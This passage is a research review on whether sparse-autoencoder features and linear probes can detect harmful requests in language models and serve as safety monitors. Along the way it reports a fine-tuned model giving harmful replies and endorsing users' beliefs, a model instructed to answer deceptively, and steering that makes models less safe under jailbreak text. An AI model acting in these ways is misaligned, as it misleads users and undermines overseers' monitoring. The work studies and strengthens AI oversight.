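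The same study tested one feature in a way much closer to what a harm feature needs. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have been detecting spelling mistakes. The researchers found that it also responded to similar bugs in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. The English typos are look-alikes because they are also misspellings but don't break a program.

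### The safety-related features of 2024

Templeton and colleagues found features for topics including insecure code, hatred, flattery, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons. In their published examples, the "developing biological weapons" feature activates on fragments of general discussion about the threat, and the "scam emails" feature activates on both real scams and people complaining about scams. On this evidence, neither feature distinguishes a request for harmful help from a description of wrongdoing.

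A broader harm feature was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The researchers found it by looking for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the reply to a request for drug-making instructions. This links the feature to refusal, but it doesn't show how the feature responds to a pharmacology question or to a harmful request that the model answers.

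Researchers often used a few prompts about a concept to find features, and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. This removes features that respond to punctuation or sentence form. Whether it also removes features that respond to topic depends on how similar the contrasting prompts are to the original ones.

A missing feature is also weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A model may therefore recognise an unusual type of fraud even if no feature is labelled for it.

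The same study compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using automatically written labels for both. The labels predicted the features' activations better than the neurons', and the features got higher specificity ratings than neurons in the preceding layer. But the comparison didn't use matched harmful and benign texts, so it is weak evidence about whether a feature or a neuron would make the better harm detector.

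### Labels that fail on new sentences

A few well-chosen sentences can show that a feature's label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues tested publicly available SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. One had the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which sounds useful for a safety monitor. It was active on a sentence about dangerous workplaces and on one about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset, so it apparently responded to the word "exposure".

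Another feature, labelled as referring to coffee, was active on "coffin" because both words begin with the same token. A third, for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". The examples are hand-picked, and many other features matched their labels, but each error took only a sentence or two to find.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels reliably distinguish similar features. A single layer had five features for coffee, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "mentions of coffee and related terms". For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label well. The matching feature responded most strongly of the five for only two of these sets, and guessing would get one right on average. The result depends on their choice of words and on how they rescaled the activations. But it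 suggests caution about two features labelled "violent threats" and "descriptions of violence", because the distinction their labels imply may be untested.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran a larger check before they built their pain direction. They compared labelled features from three models on 15 contrasts, such as all pain sentences against all controls, or physical pain against harmless bodily sensations. They kept the 50 features with the largest differences in each contrast, then discarded any that appeared in fewer than three contrasts. None of the remaining 110 features reliably tracked pain. Most responded to the expression of emotion, to unpleasantness in general, or to injury, escape and recovery. One, labelled as a user expressing a subjective emotional experience, appeared in 12 of the 15 contrasts.

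The researchers also looked at seven features whose labels mentioned pain. Only one was active, in one or two contrasts. When they put "I am a human in pain" before the pain sentences, none of the seven responded.

All three models identified the pain, completing all 20 of the physical-pain sentences with the word "Pain". Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over many features with other labels, that the autoencoders may fail to isolate it, or that the models may have no distinct representation of it. Their later success with a single direction is some evidence against the last explanation, though that direction also responded to injury. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who searched the labels for "pain" would have found the wrong features.

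### Similar texts that leave a feature inactive

The examples that activate a feature also can't show how many similar texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's score is the share of new texts that activate it. They call this score sensitivity. It is close to a true-positive rate, so "hit rate" is a clearer name here.

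One study sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Excluding features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the texts were shortened left 2,061. Most of these responded to a large share of the new texts. But of the 1,347 whose automatic labels predicted their activations very well, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those to no more than a fifth.

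Chance can't explain this. If a feature's true hit rate were 90% and the texts were independent, the probability of five or fewer hits out of ten would be about 0.16%, or roughly two features in 1,347. Poor imitations don't explain it either. Human raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the feature.

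Larger autoencoders had lower hit rates, averaging 92–94% with 65,000 features and 85–87% with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broad one on texts that both describe. Because training penalises the use of many features at once, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra if algebra has its own feature. In the same way, a feature for violence could stay inactive on a stabbing if knife attacks have their own feature, and a monitor that checked only the violence feature would miss the stabbing.

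The study is probably better evidence about features for common concepts than about features for harm. It included only features that yielded at least 15 examples from two million tokens of general text, and features for serious crimes may yield fewer. The new texts are also close imitations of the old ones, so a feature that responded to every text about explosives, harmful or not, could have a perfect hit rate.

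### Selecting features with matched pairs

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, used contrasting pairs to find features for four subjects: pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They had a language model rewrite each query to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the wording as close as possible. A feature became a candidate if it passed thresholds on

precision = active originals / (active originals + active rewrites)

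recall = active originals / all originals

The collection has 10,000 pairs of originals and rewrites, and the researchers labelled 1,758 features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The rewrites control for sentence form far better than ordinary web text does. If a feature is active on 40 of 100 originals and 10 of their 100 rewrites, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

But the rewriting removes a subject whether or not the original text was harmful. A terrorism feature might respond equally to a request for help with an attack and to a history student's question about one. If the terrorism were removed from both, the feature would stop activating on both, so its precision would be 100%. Showing that a feature responds to harm would require pairs of harmful and benign texts on the same topic, like Schwarz's.

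The labels were also only a rough guide to when the features were active. With the best of three labelling models, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance. For 80% of the labels, the correlation exceeded 0.2, the level the researchers treat as interpretable.

Some of the case studies show details that are lost in the average. In one, Weng, Zheng and colleagues gave the model the addresses of 20 pornographic websites and asked what each was for. They interpret one feature as responding to explicit content and two others as responding to the form of the address. All three were nearly inactive on OnlyFans, although the model confidently described it as an adult site. The features had therefore captured only part of what the model used to answer.

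The number of safety features also depended on how many features the autoencoder allowed to be active on a token. The researchers trained several autoencoders on the same part of the same layer, varying only this limit. They found 366 safety features with a limit of 20, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000. The language model was the same each time, so a count of harm features reflects the autoencoder at least as much as the model.

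### The best of many features

Searching thousands of features for the one that best separates two sets of prompts produces a good score even when none of them has anything to do with harm. For an unrelated feature, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. One feature will rarely get far above 0.6 by luck, but the best of many will. The following table gives the typical best AUROC among features that are all unrelated to harm.

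| Features searched | 50 prompts per class | 500 prompts per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 32,000 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 12 million | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last row is approximately the number of features that were ever active in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder. The calculation assumes that features are independent and that scores are never tied. Real SAE features are related to one another and are zero on many prompts, so luck should raise the best AUROC less than the calculation suggests. A feature that scores best only by luck has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new prompts.

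Testing a feature on new prompts from the same source doesn't help if nearly all the harmful prompts share a stock phrase, because the search will find the feature for that phrase. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are especially prone to this problem. They studied features for step-by-step reasoning, which often comes with words such as "wait" and "therefore".

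Their argument treats an activation as a stable cue plus a part that varies from one text to the next:

*h* = *a* × (cue direction) + *b* × (variation spread over *m* other directions)

The autoencoder has to represent *h*, with a penalty of *λ* for each unit of total feature strength. If the directions are all perpendicular and each has its own feature, the best solution moves each component towards zero by *λ*/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than *λ*/2.

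With *a* = *b* = 1, *m* = 100 and *λ* = 0.4, the cue's component falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length survives. The varying part has the same total squared length on average, but it is spread over 100 directions, so a typical component is only 0.1. About 95% of these components fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and disappear, leaving only about 1% of the squared length. A recurring word would therefore get a clear feature, while the many forms that reasoning can take would nearly vanish. Requests for harmful help, unlike stock phrases, are also very varied.

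This is an idealised case, because a real autoencoder learns its own directions and could have separate features for different kinds of reasoning or harm. So Ma and colleagues also ran experiments on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and other text, using a measure similar to d-prime. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

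They then had a language model look for counterexamples to some of the remaining features. The model wrote passages that sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a chatty complaint about a coffee machine, and paraphrased real reasoning until the feature stopped responding. No feature they examined passed all their tests.

The word test alone doesn't prove that a feature doesn't respond to reasoning. It compares activation with and without the inserted words, so a feature's activation could rise noticeably and still be far higher on real reasoning. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the largest effect among several ways of inserting words, which made them more likely to find a large one. The paraphrases are stronger evidence because they keep the reasoning but remove the feature's response. To test a harm feature the same way, researchers would insert the words that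 most activate it into harmless prompts and reword harmful requests without changing what they ask for.

### When one token dominates the score

Some features activate far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word. For example, Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reached an activation of 156 on this marker, and a feature for weight loss reached 100.5.

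High feature activation on the opening marker can ruin a score that combines tokens. For example, if a harm feature has an activation of 150 on the opening marker, 12 on one word of a harmful request, and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 150 whether or not the prompt is harmful, so the AUROC is 0.5. Averaging also fails, because the average depends mostly on the prompt's length. A harmless prompt of 10 tokens scores 15, while a harmful one of 50 tokens scores 162/50, or about 3.2. Leaving out the opening marker fixes both problems.

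Very large activations can also affect which features an autoencoder learns, because training penalises the squared error. Suppose the marker's activation has a length of 500 and an ordinary word's has a length of 10. A 4% error on the marker gives a squared error of 20² = 400, four times the squared error from losing the ordinary word's activation completely (10² = 100). Training may then use features to reconstruct the marker's activation very precisely. Dividing all activations by a common factor, as Templeton and colleagues did before training, does not change this ratio.

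Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled as discussing climate change was active on about 97% of tokens. Knowing that this feature is active is therefore almost useless for monitoring, and any useful information would have to come from how strongly it activates.

### Features as classifiers for biological harm

A classifier can use many features at once, which avoids relying on any one label. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried this at Anthropic with prompts related to biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained one logistic regression on SAE features and another on raw activations, mostly using prompts written by language models. They describe the results as preliminary.

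Classifiers trained on features and on ordinary activations did about equally well. Features did slightly better on most of the synthetic test sets when the classifier used each feature's maximum over the prompt, and ordinary activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Features had the clearest gain on prompts translated into other languages or put into encodings such as base64, where their AUROC was 0.96 against 0.90. In one example, a biology student's harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was written in text-message spelling. The ordinary classifier judged it differently from the same question in standard English, while the feature classifier correctly called both harmless, which is some evidence that its judgments depend less on how a prompt is written.

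Inspecting the feature classifier showed that one feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headings, which have no obvious bearing on biological harm. In three of the synthetic datasets, this feature was active on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless, so the classifier had learned a habit of the people or models that made the data.

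When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts. Removing a false cue should lower performance on data that shares it, so the drop doesn't mean that the classifier has become worse at detecting harm.

They also trained a small decision tree, which was less accurate but easy to read. Its simplest version used three features that respond to dangerous pathogens and to ways of handling or spreading them, so a lecture on laboratory safety could activate all three.

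### Why ordinary probes generalised better on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected features to help probes classify unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able than one using the whole activation to learn accidental differences between harmful and benign training prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, with about 4,000 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from other sources.

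Both classes included prompts designed to be hard to recognise. Some harmful requests had jailbreak text attached. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for an innocuous task on its wording, such as counting the words. The test set used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as capitalising the text or finding synonyms. A word list would struggle to tell these harmless prompts from harmful ones, because they contain a harmful request in full.

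An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, although training the autoencoder further on chat conversations narrowed the gap. Probes that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team added the jailbreak text to harmful prompts, so the ordinary probe may have succeeded by treating the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm, as Mishra and colleagues' probes did. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is still informative, since both could have used that style.

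Part of the gap comes from information the autoencoder loses. Probes trained on its approximation of the activations did slightly worse than probes trained on the activations themselves. Bricken and colleagues had found that the part of the activation their features left out was about as useful on its own for detecting biological harm as the features were. They suspected that the penalty on feature strength leaves a little of every feature in that leftover part.

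The DeepMind team had several possible explanations for the rest but couldn't tell which was right. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the ordinary probe can combine many concepts but a handful of features can't capture them all. Or the model may have such a concept, but the autoencoder failed to learn it. The sparse probe may also have chosen features that happened to work on the training prompts. This result and other disappointing tests led the team to put less effort into SAEs.

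Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs split activations into human concepts. Marks argued that even an SAE that did this perfectly might not give better probes, because a classifier that depends on few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. The team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a large performance gap on such a task is evidence against SAEs whatever the reason.

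A commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent but differs slightly from the benchmark's definition. An ordinary probe can be fitted to the benchmark's definition, while an SAE feature can only reflect the model's concept. The commenter proposed testing features on what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. That would measure something worthwhile, but it would favour features that represent the plan to refuse over features that represent harm.

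The team did find SAEs useful for checking data. They noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating HarmBench from Alpaca, because only the Alpaca prompts included questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before the main experiment, which also helped the ordinary probe. Another group had found similar cues without an SAE, by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

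Marks thinks a fairer test would let people remove features they know are plainly irrelevant before training the probe. The academic-formatting feature is an obvious candidate. But when Bricken and colleagues removed it, their scores fell or stayed level on most of their datasets, so the benefit of removing it could appear only on a test set where harmful and harmless prompts ask for academic formatting equally often.

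## Changing a feature to see whether the model uses it

A feature can separate harmful prompts from benign look-alikes even if no later layer uses it. The tests so far have compared a feature's responses to different prompts. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it while the model processes a prompt and see how the output changes.

### Steering and ablation

Let *d* be a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* the activation at some layer. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

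steering: *h*′ = *h* + *αd*

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

For an SAE feature, researchers usually subtract the feature's strength times its direction. The remaining layers then run as usual on *h*′.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the later layers compute a refusal score as a weighted sum *u* · *h*. Steering changes this score by *α*(*u* · *d*), and ablation changes it by −(*h* · *d*)(*u* · *d*). How well the feature separates harmful from benign prompts depends on the activations and on *d*, but not on *u*. Separation tests and intervention tests can therefore disagree, as they do for these four invented features.

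| Feature | Average on harmful prompts | Average on benign look-alikes | Weight *u* · *d* | Steering with *α* = 2 | Ablation on harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | +6 | −3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 3 | +6 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 1 | 2 | +4 | −8 |

Feature P would make a good monitor, but the model doesn't use it. Q affects refusals but doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. R is normally inactive, so the effect of steering it plays no part in how the model handles these prompts. Only S both separates the prompts and influences the score in normal use.

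Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. If two features carry the same information and either is enough to trigger a refusal, the model will still refuse when only one is removed.

### Class selectivity in image networks

Researchers studying image-recognition networks met this problem earlier. They often explained a network by pointing to units that respond mainly to one class of picture, such as dogs. Ablation studies gave conflicting results about whether such units matter. In one study, removing a unit sometimes impaired recognition of a class other than the one it mainly responded to.

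Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They measured it for each unit as

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit that averages 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's mean selectivity to the training loss, with a sign that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

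In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second network, a 20-fold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and the strongest reward reduced the first network's accuracy to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity fell too, though hardly at all in the last two layers before the output. This exception matters for harm probes because they read combinations of units. The experiment also shows what a network needs in order to learn, which may differ from what an already trained network uses.

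### Features that a probe reads and features that the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a single probe direction can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. Their probe distinguished true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the whole direction at one layer flipped the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model uses that direction.

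Removing SAE features in groups of 16 flipped 6.8% of the model's answers when the features were those most closely aligned with the probe, and 0.7% when they were random. Removing features that were both aligned with the probe and influential by a separate estimate flipped 12.1%, although this changed the probe's score less than a third as much as removing the most aligned features did. The features that most affected the probe's score were therefore not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

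*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar split. Features that scored highly for responding to a concept's words were relatively poor at steering a model towards the concept, while features that scored highly for their effect on the output were much better. But a feature can do both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found that, in a driving model, features that responded to added stop signs or pedestrians also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified those features.

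A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 clinical messages, 144 of which described hazards. A probe detected the hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of them, or 73% with a better method of reading the replies. The researchers set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the levels they had when the model caught a hazard. This changed no outcomes, and neither did changing random features.

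Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, so it may not have isolated the right features, and they did not show that any feature at that layer could change a reply. Steering the same model with a different direction partly worked. At high strength, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught.

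The probe's score is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign messages came from real patients. A rule that flagged every physician-written message would have an AUROC of 0.83 without assessing danger.

### Suppressing harm features and measuring refusal features

Zhao and colleagues' reversed question suggested that a harm direction is more than a refusal direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation between harm and refusal among SAE features in two chat models. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they identified a small set of features that influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B appeared in every category's set, and they called these refusal features. They called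 the rest harm features because these seemed to represent particular subjects such as violence or drugs.

They then suppressed the harm features and measured by what fraction the refusal features' activity fell. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do.

| Model | Fall in refusal features: harm features suppressed | Fall in refusal features: random features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I": harm | Fall in probability of "I": random |
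| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the first group of features influences the second. The random control contained 100 times as many features, but it is weaker than it seems because the intervention rescales each feature's strength, which does nothing to features that are inactive on the prompt, as most SAE features are. A stricter control would use features that are equally active on the prompt but unrelated to harm.

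The experiment doesn't show that the harm features represent harm rather than topic, because Yeo and colleagues did not test them on benign look-alikes. They also considered only features that pointed in a similar direction to refusal, so they would have missed any harm feature that pointed in a different direction.

One study compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which the models answered. In Llama, refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions and harm features only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%. Llama's result fits the idea that a model can recognise harm and still comply, but the harm features would show the same pattern if they tracked only the topic, because disguising a request usually leaves its topic unchanged.

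Yeo and colleagues also report that a classifier using only the refusal features handled disguised requests better than a probe on the full activations. But their scoring counted "harmless" as the correct label for a harmful request that the model answered. The full-activation probe for Llama scored 3% on these requests because it called 97% of them harmful, which is what a harm monitor should do. The test set they describe contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure how often that probe would raise false alarms.

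### An infectious disease feature and a laboratory question

A topic feature can cause a refusal even when the request is harmless. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) wrote three harmless prompts that they expected Gemma 2 2B to come close to refusing. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging someone, a way to run a laboratory experiment on the effect of a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three.

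For each prompt, the researchers calculated which early features, if strengthened, would most increase the later refusal signal. They then added some of these features, one at a time, to the activations for the prompt but not the reply. The candidates for the laboratory question included features for death, infectious disease, medicine and the apocalypse. When they added the infectious disease feature, the model refused and mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen", although the user had not said the bacteria were dangerous. Adding a scam feature made the model refuse the payment question and explain that it would not help with scams.

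The automatic label for the infectious disease feature describes words about such diseases and their surveillance. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on questions about vaccines or hospital hygiene, which would make it a poor harm detector. Yet steering with it made the model refuse, as one would expect from a harm feature.

The model may use disease as one sign of danger among several, so that adding the disease feature pushes a borderline request over the threshold for harm. Or the added feature may change what the request appears to be about, so that later layers process it as a question about handling a pathogen. In both cases, the feature helps cause the model to classify the request as harmful without itself representing harm. Adding the feature to a question about hand-washing would help show whether the topic of disease is enough or whether the effect depends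 on what the user asks for.

A commenter on the work pointed out that a model may decide to refuse first and make up a reason afterwards, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The researchers also have better evidence, from inside the model. For the hugging prompt, the selected features raised the refusal signal more than random features did. But the researchers tested only three handpicked prompts and one arbitrarily chosen layer, which can't show how often topic features have this effect.

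### Side effects of steering

Changing a feature may also affect behaviour that the researcher didn't intend to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such side effects specificity. This differs from the neuroscientists' term, which concerns what causes a response and not what an intervention does. They distinguish three kinds:

- general specificity, when fluency and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic stay the same
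- control specificity, when closely related behaviour stays the same
- robust specificity, when that related behaviour also stays the same under unfamiliar conditions, such as a jailbreak

Their main experiment aimed to make four chat models refuse fewer benign look-alikes while still refusing harmful requests. The table gives results before and after steering with a mean-difference direction. The safety scores come from a moderation model, and higher is safer.

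| Model | Look-alikes answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

General abilities mostly held up, and safety on plain harmful requests changed little. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in every model with all five steering methods. The paper describes the fall in Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, relative to its starting score of 0.55. One method first removed the part of the steering direction that lay along a direction for refusing harmful requests, and safety under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

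The results on plain harmful requests were good partly because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best combined answering look-alikes with refusing harmful requests. They did not tune it on jailbreaks. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, which may be why steering meant for harmless requests also affected the jailbreak requests. A direction that seems to control only false refusals on ordinary prompts can therefore also affect other decisions.

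### Choosing features by their effect

An autoencoder has too many features to steer with one by one, so researchers often shortlist those whose activation differs most between two conditions, a method that would put feature P from the earlier table at the top although the model ignores it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared this method with one that estimates each feature's effect:

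attribution ≈ (activation − average activation) × (change in the reply's log-probability per unit of activation)

Like the formula for ablation, this is a product, so a feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and affects the reply. P would score zero because it has no effect, and R because it is inactive. The estimate assumes the effect per unit of activation stays about the same as the activation changes, which is often only roughly true.

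Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI studied a model that gave harmful replies on many subjects after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They ranked features by the difference in attribution between 35 bad replies and 35 acceptable ones to the same prompts. They also ranked them by the difference in activation between this model and a well-behaved one. They steered with the top 100 features from each list, and GPT-5 graded the replies.

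More of the features chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. This supports choosing features by effect, but the lists were also built from different comparisons, one between replies from a single model and the other between two models.

The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased harmful replies by 53% in one case and inappropriate endorsements by 40% in the other. The texts that activated it most were emotionally charged political arguments, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. It can cause harmful replies, but those texts give no evidence that it would identify harmful requests; for example, an angry editorial might activate it more than a calmly worded plan for fraud.

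### Changes far outside the normal range

A large enough change to a model's activations can alter its output without resembling anything that happens in normal use. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the lengths of two effective steering vectors with the change in activation that occurs naturally when good examples replace scrambled ones in the prompt. The vector for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model was 77 times as long as the typical natural change, and the vector for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model was 26 times as long.

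The researchers measured a reference effect by copying the activations from the good prompt into the scrambled one at the chosen layer and all later ones. Steering with full-size vectors achieved 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When they shrank the vectors to the natural size, steering achieved less than 2% in both.

They also steered with other directions of the same length. In Llama, none of these had much of the desired effect. In Qwen, three directions built from other comparisons worked at least as well as the intended one, and a random direction had 18% of the reference effect. Without these controls, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence about the intended direction in particular. Tagliabue and colleagues also used comparison directions when they steered with their pain direction.

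These two settings were chosen because steering worked well in them, but the problem is more general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common methods, including some that use mean differences or SAEs, produce activations outside the natural distribution. Researchers can check for this by comparing the changed activations with natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the changed activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. For a harm direction, a reasonable limit on the size of the change would be the usual difference in score between harmful requests and their benign look-alikes.

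### Effects that combine two unrelated directions

Even a moderate intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model in which one direction records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on gender, so there is no reason for the model to connect the two directions.

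A third direction lies halfway between the gender and verb directions, at 45° to each. If "man" and "woman" differ by 4 units along the gender direction and not at all along the verb direction, their projections onto this diagonal differ by 4/√2. Copying the value for "woman" into the sentence about a man moves its activation by that amount along the diagonal, which shifts it by (4/√2) × (1/√2) = 2 units along the verb direction. That may be enough to turn "is" into "are", which would make it look as if the model chose its verbs by gender.

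Sutter and colleagues found interventions of this kind in real models by training the interventions to produce the desired effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, one intervention appeared to control whether the model carried a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on those dimensions, though the model may normally use them, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

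A mean-difference direction could combine unrelated directions in the same way. Suppose it is the sum of 3 units of a dangerous-topic direction and 1 unit of a refusal direction. It would separate bomb requests from requests for cat names mainly by topic, and steering with it would cause refusals because of the refusal direction. It would pass both the separation and steering tests even though neither part represents harm. Testing the parts separately, as Tiwari and colleagues did for truth, could reveal this.

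A stricter test is whether later steps use the changed value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the state internally without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the new state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. When the researchers also changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the intervention had not just pushed the model towards one answer.

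The equivalent for harm would be a change that makes the model refuse a request, say that the request could cause harm, and rank it as more dangerous than a similar one. Zhao and colleagues used their reversed question to test the second of these effects.

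## Probes built as monitors

A monitor can use a signal that the model itself does not use, but almost every request it screens is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can make most of its flags wrong. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A probe with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about as good as the better probes in open models, flags 80 of these and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate drops to 0.1% and the true-positive rate stays the same, 80 of about 1,080 flags are correct, or about 7%.

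In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%. A company that refused every request its probe flagged would therefore refuse mostly legitimate users.

### Passing suspicious requests to a second classifier

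One solution is to use the probe only to select requests for closer inspection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model processes a request and writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange and produces its own score. The system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

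The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records a monitor's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because it includes any harmful requests the system caught. So the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic. But if one request in 10,000 was harmful, only one flag in five would be correct, even if the system caught every harmful request.

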